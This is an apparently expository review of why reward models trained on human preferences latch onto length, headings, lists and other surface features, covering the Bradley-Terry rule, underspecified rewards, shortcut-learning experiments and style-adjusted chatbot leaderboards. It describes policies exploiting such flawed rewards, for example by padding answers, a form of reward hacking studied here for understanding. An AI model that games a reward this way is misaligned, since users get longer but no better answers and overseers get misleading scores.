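# Length, formatting and tone as shortcuts in reward models trained on human preferences

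## How a reward is fitted to human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. They use RLHF where no program can check an answer, for example when judging whether advice is helpful. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside two other stages of a modern model's later training: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

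Chat models trained with a reward model fitted to human preferences often write more than the question needs, overuse headings and bullet points, and fall back on vague generalities. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, gather reports of these habits and interpret them as signs that the reward model has fitted the wrong thing. One possible explanation is that the network already represents length and formatting before it sees any human judgement, in a form that training can use more easily than a concept of a good answer.

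### What one label leaves open

Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to improve their sleep. An early language model answers in one sentence, which recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a dark, quiet bedroom. A newer style of answer has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The short answer contains no errors, but suppose a rater prefers the longer one.

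A network could learn many things from that label. Compared with the rejected answer, the second answer contains more advice, but it is also longer, has headings and bullets, and mentions a clinician. The label doesn't record which of these differences led the rater to choose it, and the rater may not know either.

More pairs help only if they differ in the right ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset in which people judged answers from many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but the pair is equally good evidence that raters prefer longer answers or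 answers with caveats. Separating these explanations would require pairs in which the short answer is right, the long one is wrong, and the rater notices.

A surface feature is a property of an answer that a reader can check without judging its content, such as length, lists, bold text or a confident phrase. The quality concept is whatever representation of "a better answer" inside the network matches what the raters had to judge. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training and that the network uses instead of the intended feature.

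Shortcuts are an old problem in reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies to the right. An agent that has learned to run right behaves the same there as one that has learned to fetch the coin, and the difference shows only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from comparisons and found that irrelevant features in the data and noise in the stated preferences both made the fitted reward worse. Agents that optimised such a reward scored highly on it and poorly on the true one.

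Length is a less clear case of a shortcut than the coin's position, because a longer answer can simply contain more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grants that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter test, under which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. By that test, length is spurious only if two answers that match in everything else, including correctness and clarity, deserve the same reward. Often nobody can establish this. A more workable criticism is that a reward model over-relies on length, meaning that it gives length more weight than the raters' choices justify.

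### The network before the reward

A reward model starts as a language model. Pretraining teaches that model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by adjusting its weights so that it assigns as high a probability as possible to a very large body of text. The resulting model does little besides continue text. For example, when Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush, followed by stray web-page text about executive orders and gambling law.

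Fine-tuning continues training the same weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through fine-tuning and the later stages of training, completes the same prompt with Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

Each layer of the network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activations. Liu and colleagues report 768 numbers per token in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Researchers can use a linear probe to test whether the activations contain information about a feature of the text, such as whether it has a bulleted list. They collect the activations for many texts, label each text for the feature, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum predicts the label. If the probe also works on new texts,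 the feature can be predicted from a single weighted sum of the activations, but this does not show that the network uses the feature.

### From choices to scores

The reward is trained on preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, one holds human judgements of long answers to questions (19,600 examples), another takes its labels from upvotes on technical forums, and the third generates its worse answers by instructing a model to be unhelpful. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), time pressure, cultural context and ambiguous instructions can affect human judgements, and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

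To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained network, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a head that outputs one number, the reward. The head usually reads the activations at the last token of the answer, which can draw on everything before it. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, φ the activations and η the weights of the head. A reward head is a linear probe whose labels are human choices, except that training usually changes the underlying network as well. At the first training step, though, the head can use only the information that earlier training left in the activations.

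What connects the number to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. The larger the gap between the rewards, the closer the probability comes to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

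Suppose that partway through training, the short answer to the sleep question has a reward of 0.4 and the long one 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the long answer a 69% chance of being the rater's choice. If the rater chose it, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose the short one, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability of the observed choice. A choice of the long answer therefore pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.31, which would fall to 0.12 at a gap of 2. The gap stops changing when the pushes from raters who chose each answer balance, so it would stay at 0.8 if 69 raters in 100 preferred the long answer. The fitted gap thus reflects how often people choose one answer over the other, which need not track how much better it is.

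The rule assumes that a single score lies behind all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which this assumption fails. First, preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when a different attribute decides each comparison. Second, raters differ, and if several kinds of rater contribute, no finite dataset of pairwise choices alone is enough to recover the mixture. A reward model fitted to such data averages over the raters' preferences, so if some raters check facts while others skim for structure, the score reflects both habits.

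### What the scores are for

The model that produces the answers is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. It is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the standard algorithm in early systems, limits how far each update can go and trains an additional network to reduce the noise in its estimates. Group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, does without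 that network: it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the group. In both cases there is a formula for the policy that training aims at:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

π_ref is the policy at the start and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the gap of 0.8 from the sleep example multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by about 2.2. With β = 0.2 it multiplies them by about 55.

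Direct preference optimisation, DPO, drops the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

so any fine-tuned policy already implies a reward, namely how much more likely it makes an answer than the reference policy did. The prompt term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley-Terry rule and trains the policy on the pairs directly. The reward is now implicit, but DPO fits it to the same choices by the same rule, so it inherits whatever those choices leave undecided.

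### Many rewards fit the same choices

Human comparisons don't fully determine the reward, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the policy that training aims for.

The trouble lies in features that move together. Go back to the South African pair and give each answer two marks, 1 or 0 for long and 1 or 0 for correct. The chosen answer has both marks and the rejected one has neither. Three different rewards then fit the pair equally well, and they part ways on a new pair in which a short correct answer meets a long wrong one:

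| Reward | Probability of the observed choice | Probability of the short correct answer on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × long | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 × correct | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 × long + 0.4 × correct | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Adding a thousand pairs of the same kind would not change the table. If both features were equally strong in the activations and both weights started at zero, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to lower the loss) would give the features equal weight, as in the bottom row. But the features are not guaranteed to be equally strong.

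In the human-labelled dataset that Singhal and colleagues used, always picking the longer answer matches the rater's choice on only 55.7% of pairs, so many pairs are evidence against a preference for length. With enough clean comparisons, a fit could estimate the effects of length and correctness separately. Noisy labels make this harder, as do the thousands of activation directions on which the network can place weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a comparison does not show how much a rater valued caution or concision. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that fitted rewards support comparisons only between answers, or features, that similar training comparisons connect. This limit matters because a policy in training soon writes answers unlike any in the data.

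Lamparth and colleagues hold that preference data cannot fully determine the reward, however large the sample. This looks too strong for length itself, since in some pairs the longer answer is not the more correct one. But the claim is right about raters' motives, because no number of choices can show whether people who favour long answers value the length or mistake it for substance.

Experiments show that the fit is loose. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. For dialogue, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they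 picked different ones more than half the time. Models from one run also scored the answers picked by another run's model markedly lower than that model did, while models that shared its pretraining agreed with it more. This suggests that the different picks were not just ties between about equally good answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports milder disagreement among ten reward heads on one shared network, whose scores differed by more than a constant.

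When the preference pairs don't determine the reward, the starting network is a likely influence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two small networks, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical data and settings. They then had each model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based model did, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about love and family higher. This gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on more pairs made the final gap smaller, but offsetting the difference between these two networks appeared to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models built on Qwen networks still differed from those built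 on Llama or Gemma after 100,000 pairs. The test used single words about values, so it is not direct evidence about length or bullet points, but it does show that the starting network can affect the reward even when the human choices are identical.

The same could hold for the features of an answer. Any network that predicts text well has to track how long a passage has run and whether it is inside a list. It may also hold something like a concept of a good answer, and some researchers hope that reward training will find that concept and reuse it. Surface features and the quality concept may differ in predictivity (how often each agrees with the label) and in availability (how easily the network can read and use each one). When both fit the raters' choices, which one does gradient descent lead the reward model to use, and why?

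## What makes one feature cheaper to learn than another

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) that the features a network uses depend on both how well they predict the label (predictivity) and how easily the network can extract them (availability). A reward model may therefore rely on a feature that only weakly predicts raters' choices if that feature is much easier to use than a stronger predictor.

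### Predictivity and availability

Take a feature z whose sign points to one class or the other, and a label y that is +1 or −1. Then

predictivity = P(y = sign(z))

In a preference pair, z could be the length of answer 1 minus the length of answer 2, with y = +1 if the rater chose answer 1. By this measure, length had a predictivity of 0.557 in the human-labelled dataset that Singhal and colleagues used. A value of 0.5 would mean that length gave no information about the rater's choice. Computing predictivity requires only the data, not a network.

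Availability is harder to define. Hermann and colleagues use the term for the factors that make a network use a feature more than the feature's statistics alone would predict. By itself, this definition is circular, because we would call length available on the grounds that the network over-relies on it, then use availability to explain the over-reliance. Availability can explain over-reliance only if researchers set or measure it separately from the outcome. They have done this by amplifying a feature in the input, testing how well a probe can read it before training, or analysing how fast gradient descent would learn it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition, but suspects that the rival measures mostly rise and fall together because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the feature.

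A feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can detect it, can differ greatly from how well it predicts whether an answer is right. The truth of a medical answer's main claim is an excellent guide but may be very hard to detect, whereas the answer's character count is a poor guide that is trivial to detect. Availability also depends on the network, so a feature that is hard for one pretrained model to detect may be easy for another.

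### Measuring availability in bits

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call availability "extractability" and measure it by minimum description length. For example, a sender and a receiver might have the same 1,000 texts, but only the sender knows which ones contain a bulleted list. The sender wants to transmit the 1,000 yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. With no model, each label takes one bit. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

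The probe has to learn from labels already sent, so the sender works in blocks. The first block goes at one bit per label. Both sides train the probe on it and use the result to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. Here is the bill for two invented features, with the probability that the probe gives to the correct label in brackets:

| Labels in the block | Easy feature, bits | Hard feature, bits |
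|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 125 | 9 (0.95) | 92 (0.60) |
| 250 | 19 (0.95) | 129 (0.70) |
| 500 | 37 (0.95) | 37 (0.95) |
| Total | 190 | 383 |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so the two features would score the same on a test of final accuracy. The hard feature has twice the description length because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

Unlike the linear probe of the previous section, the probe that Lovering and colleagues use can change every weight in the network during training. Their measure therefore reflects how quickly fine-tuning can pick up a feature, whether or not a single weighted sum of the original activations captures it. It also includes the probe's own errors. In some of their synthetic tests, the probe overfitted the small early blocks so badly that the code was longer than one bit per label. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing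 two features in the same network, and they use the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is a spurious feature and t is the target feature that determines the label. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to learn.

### Two features in one reward

To see how a difference in availability affects training, suppose a small reward model's head takes only two inputs for each preference pair. The length signal is +4 if answer 1 is longer and −4 if it is shorter. The quality signal is +1 if answer 1 is better and −1 if it is worse. Raters choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs and the better answer in 80%. The two signals are independent given the rater's choice, so among pairs where the rater chose answer 1, whether it is longer is no evidence of whether it is better.

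The reward gap is the length weight times the length signal plus the quality weight times the quality signal. Both weights start at zero, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives every choice a probability of one half. Each pair then moves each weight by the step size η, times one minus the probability of the observed choice, times the signal, counted as positive if it agreed with the choice and negative if not. Averaged over all pairs, the first step gives

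length weight = η × 0.5 × 4 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.6η

quality weight = η × 0.5 × 1 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.3η

Each signal's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its size. Length contributes 2.4η and quality 0.3η, a ratio of eight to one. Size affects the contribution twice, once when the gradient sets the weight and again when the head applies it, so a signal four times as large has a sixteenfold advantage. Quality's higher predictivity only halves that advantage. If the two signals had been the same size, quality would have led from the first step.

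At convergence things look very different. When features are independent given the label, the best fit gives each one a contribution equal to its log-odds. For length this is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, and for quality ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Signal size has dropped out, since the fit simply compensates for the large length signal with a small weight (0.155, against 1.39 for quality). Following the same updates in small steps gives the stages in between:

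| Stage | Length contributes | Quality contributes | Probability that the short, better answer beats the long, worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one small step | 2.4η | 0.3η | just under 0.50 |
| Length reaches 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Quality draws level | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Convergence | 0.62 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

Quality takes about six times as many steps to catch up with length as length took to reach 0.5. Until then, the model picks the longer answer whenever the two features disagree, and it matches the raters on 65% of pairs. After that, it picks the better answer in those cases and matches the raters on 80% of pairs.

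Short training therefore favours length. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can also favour it, because length needs only a tiny weight to make its full contribution and quality needs a large one. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, length stays ahead however long training runs once λ exceeds about 0.31. That is a very heavy penalty for signals of this size, but the threshold falls with the square of the signals, so it would be about 0.003 if both were ten times smaller. With a light penalty and enough steps, quality overtakes length in this example.

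Real reward models are far more complicated than this, and whether the cheap feature's early lead survives in them is a question for experiments.

### Fine-tuned language models

Lovering and colleagues asked why a model fine-tuned from BERT, an early language model from Google, would ignore a better feature that BERT already represented. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model would accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words are the same. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of word overlap did have the label "follows". Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy.

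To find out when this happens, the researchers sorted the possible examples into four kinds: both the target and the spurious feature present, neither present, only the spurious feature present, and only the target present. They trained mostly on "both" and "neither" examples, where the two features always agree. They then mixed in a controlled share of spurious-only examples, which count as evidence against the spurious feature, and left out target-only examples.

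In a synthetic version, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 but no 1. It kept using the spurious feature when the target was that the first and last numbers match, even if a large share of the examples contradicted that feature.

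In the natural-language version, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The task used 20 pairs of target and spurious features. One of the spurious features was sentence length, so in some training sets the grammatical sentences were also the longer ones. For each pair, the team recorded the smallest share of examples with only the spurious feature at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect, with an F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.99. The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer of these examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. It was weaker, at −0.50, for GPT-2, the model in the study most like the networks behind today's reward models. When the target was the easier feature, models learned it even from data in which the spurious feature fitted the labels perfectly.

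Of the older experiments, this one is closest to reward modelling, because it also puts a new head on a pretrained network and trains both on labels. Its evidence is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest first training a model on a task that makes the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether its behaviour changes. They also suggest a demanding standard for probing, under which a network encodes a feature sufficiently only if the feature is as available as the surface features of the text. By that standard, a quality concept that a probe finds in a reward model's activations would be sufficiently encoded only if it were about as easy to extract as length.

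*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) applies the same design to reinforcement learning. GPT-2 received the opening of a film review with a short prefix and had to continue it. The reward was higher for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for negative text otherwise. A separate sentiment classifier scored the text, and PPO trained the policy. The table gives each task's description lengths, their ratio, and the share of spurious-only prompts the policy needed before it earned a high reward on such prompts.

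| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits, spurious / target | Ratio | Counter-evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | A dash at the start | 171 / 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 117 / 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 / 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dollar sign, placed second | A hash sign | 169 / 127 | 1.33 | none |
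| A dollar sign, placed first | A hash sign | 169 / 107 | 1.58 | none |
| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 897 / 159 | 5.64 | none |

The top and bottom rows use almost the same two features with the roles reversed. GPT-2 relies on the dash in both rows, as a shortcut in the top one and as the right answer in the bottom one, because counting spaces is close to impossible for it.

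Training never included prompts with the target but not the spurious feature, and for most tasks the policy did not reliably learn to respond to the target on such prompts, even with counter-evidence. With the space-counting target and plenty of counter-evidence, reward also fell sharply on prompts that had both features, perhaps because the policy had learned to always write negative text.

Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of features at a time, on small models, and discarded runs in which training failed on the simplest prompts. A more serious difference from chat training is that their spurious feature is in the prompt, which the policy cannot change, and the reward is always computed from the correct target. When a reward model over-relies on length, by contrast, the reward is wrong and the policy can make its answers longer. The experiment is good evidence that features that are easy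 for the starting network to use stay easy during reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the reward itself depends on the shortcut.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

In both of those designs, the target feature determined the label perfectly. No feature does this in preference data, and other experiments have compared two features that each predict the label imperfectly.

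Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The hard feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or operation, which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement varied between 50% and 100%. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. They had just 256 training examples, so the experiment tests learning from scarce data.

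In the same work, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Colour, which a probe could read best from the untrained network, became the dominant feature. Shape became harder to read in some layers than it had been before training. If reward training behaves similarly, it might weaken a quality concept learned in pretraining, rather than just leave it unused. This is a conjecture, because their networks started from random weights rather than pretrained ones.

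Hermann and colleagues separated the two properties more cleanly by building data in which they could set each one independently. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut feature had a lower or equal predictivity, but the researchers multiplied its signal by a larger factor before adding both into a 100-number input. Some reliance on the shortcut is correct when the features are correlated, so they calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on it and defined bias as the network's reliance beyond that amount. This matches over-reliance in a reward model, except that the baseline is an ideal classifier instead of the raters' own choices.

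With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. Adding layers made the bias worse. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This fits the worked example, in which a linear head on fixed activations recovered fully. It also suggests that real reward models, whose heads sit on deep nonlinear networks, would recover less fully than the example did.

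The paper's theory covers two-layer networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. Let a be the amplification of a feature, and μ the distance of its class average from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. (A predictivity of 0.8 corresponds to μ = 0.84, and 0.65 to μ = 0.39.) A linear network has no bias towards amplified features. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. In the worked example, this product is 0.84 for quality and 4 × 0.39, or about 1.5, for length, so the network is more sensitive to length. An amplification of about 2.2 would be enough for this. The proof relies on approximations, including very small variance within each class, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth-order derivative. The proof gives the direction of the bias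 but not its size.

Unlike Lovering and colleagues, this group also changed availability directly in realistic images. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird, and the networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. When the researchers removed patches of background, enlarged the bird or took the colour out of the background, accuracy on mismatched photographs went up. This is causal evidence that availability affects how much a network relies on a feature, though it comes from vision networks.

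### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

More recent theory goes further into why amplified features have a head start. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training, and it splits the learning problem into separate directions, each with its own eigenvalue λ. Under a squared-error loss, the error remaining along a direction after time t is

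error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt)

A model learns directions with large eigenvalues quickly. If two features have eigenvalues of 16 and 1, the error on the second is still at 75% of its starting value when the error on the first has fallen to 1%.

Lim and colleagues study training data that falls into clusters, most of it in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. They show that the large clusters produce the large eigenvalues, which explains why networks learn shortcuts first. They also find that the advantage of larger clusters can persist after training, even in a linear network. For example, one cluster might have 40% of the examples and another 10%, with perpendicular averages, each at distance 2 from the origin. Their formula gives the two directions final weights of 0.31 and 0.14 if the average variance within clusters is 1, and 0.50 and 0.49 if it is 0.01. Hermann and colleagues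 assumed small variance in their proof, which may be why they found no bias in linear networks. But part of what Lim and colleagues describe looks to me like predictivity, because a larger cluster also accounts for more of the training labels.

They also address a rival explanation, that cross-entropy loss (the family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss) causes shortcuts by pushing for an ever larger margin between classes. Their theory and small two-dimensional experiments show that, with a strong penalty on large outputs, cross-entropy training gives the same decision boundary as squared-error training, and that boundary still favours the shortcut.

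For real networks they propose a measure of availability that needs no artificial data:

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here g is the list of labels that a feature would assign to the training examples, K is the kernel computed on those examples, and ‖K‖ is its overall size. The value is high when the feature lines up with the directions that the network learns fastest. On two image datasets, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. This is limited support, because the shortcut labels were themselves derived from the trained network's predictions. A better test used digit images with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. The patch's availability rose as it grew from one pixel to seven pixels square. The measure can still miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

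### More pretraining and more data

If a feature's availability depends on the network, better pretraining might make the intended feature easy enough to learn that the model uses it instead of the shortcut. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They pretrained 12 small versions on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public model, trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned 20 classification tasks in which a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", always agreed with a surface feature, such as sentence length or title case. In the test sentences, the two features pointed to different labels.

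Models needed far less pretraining text to represent grammatical features than to rely on them. Those with little pretraining already represented these features, since they could learn them from unambiguous data, but they still followed the surface feature when both fit the training data. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it needed few or no corrective examples to do so reliably.

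A test without weight updates gave similarly mixed results. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* gave GPT-3 models prompts with a few examples whose labels fitted two features equally well.

In these 2023 experiments, both models labelled sentences by sentiment far more than by length, so a content feature can be easier to learn than a surface feature. On two tasks with pairs of texts, though, the plain model tended to rely on shallow cues such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned model relied on meaning.

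Apart from GPT-3, the networks in these studies were tiny by current standards, and most of the tasks used templates or artificial data. Paren's work, from October 2026, is also synthetic, but it tests Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and tightly controls both availability and predictivity. The label depends on whether a hidden subset of half the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this feature less available because the network has to find the right subset among more candidates (70 for 8 bits and 3,432 for 14). Randomly flipping labels lowers the feature's predictivity.

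Transformers did better than simple feed-forward networks with noisy labels but worse with complex features. If that carries over to reward models, disagreement among raters may do less damage than the model's difficulty in detecting quality.

Paren also combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with a strong one that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures generally failed to learn the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more. But when the weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks could learn a strong feature of up to 12 bits. This goes against the simplest version of the availability account, because the weak features were easiest to learn at that length. Shorter weak features may have helped by leaving fewer irrelevant bits in the input.

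More data often helped, but as in the worked example, the networks also needed enough training steps. In tests with two competing features, both architectures used the better one in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. A Transformer learning a single 18-bit feature from 80,000 examples did no better than chance after 10,000 steps but reached 100% accuracy after 100,000 steps. Paren cautions that the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward networks and used different training settings, so the comparison between architectures was not controlled.

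## How far length and formatting predict what raters choose

In real preference data, where researchers can measure a feature's predictivity but not set it, length, lists and technical language are only modest guides to what raters choose:

| Feature | Preference data | Raters chose the answer with more of it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Long answers to questions | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Length | Anthropic's HH dialogues | 58% | 0.32 |
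| Lists | Skywork sample | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Jargon | Skywork sample | 54.4% | 0.18 |

The first figure is from Singhal and colleagues. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report the second in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, for a dataset in which people chose between two replies from an assistant. The other two come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). They examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that pools several preference datasets and is used to train many open reward models, and counted pairs in which only one answer had the feature.

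The last column shows how much extra reward a Bradley-Terry model would give the feature if that feature were its only input. The labels favour length and lists, but weakly. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match the raters on 58% of the HH pairs, while the largest dialogue reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained matched raters on about 69% of their own test pairs.

Larger differences in length come with larger effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a leaderboard where people vote in the middle of their own chats. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Most of the remainder is presumably ties, since users could also mark both answers as good or both as bad.) But when answers differ by 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, one model has probably attempted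 a much more complete answer than the other.

Scale AI's users also preferred answers with more Markdown, which a chat window displays as headings, bold text and lists. They preferred answers that took longer to load too, and the company suspects that people associate the wait with careful thinking. A reward model receives only the text, so it could learn this second preference only through a feature of the text that correlates with waiting time, such as length.

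### Rankings that adjust for style

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry rule, fitting one strength β per model where a reward model gives one score per answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the rule:

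P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature (length, headers, bold elements or lists), and each has a fitted weight γ. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens, so an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 has a z of 0.33, while 520 against 500 has a z of 0.02.

For example, suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens and model B 300, and A wins 60% of their battles. Without style terms, A leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the weight on length were 0.9 (an invented figure), length would account for 0.30 of that lead. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53% between answers of equal length. If A always wrote twice as much as B, the votes between them could not separate length from strength, so estimating the weight would require other battles.

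After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Among the style factors, length had a much larger effect than headers, bold text or lists.

Scale AI's leaderboard makes a similar adjustment for length, Markdown and loading time. The adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had noticed that o3 often returned plain text through the API, so some of its losses may have come from missing formatting rather than the content of its answers.

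These adjustments are estimated from votes rather than experiments. Li and colleagues point out that something like a worked explanation for a reasoning problem may make an answer both longer and better. Some of the model's quality would then be attributed to style. The raw ranking rewards padding, and the adjusted one can penalise useful detail, so a model's real standing may lie between them.

The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

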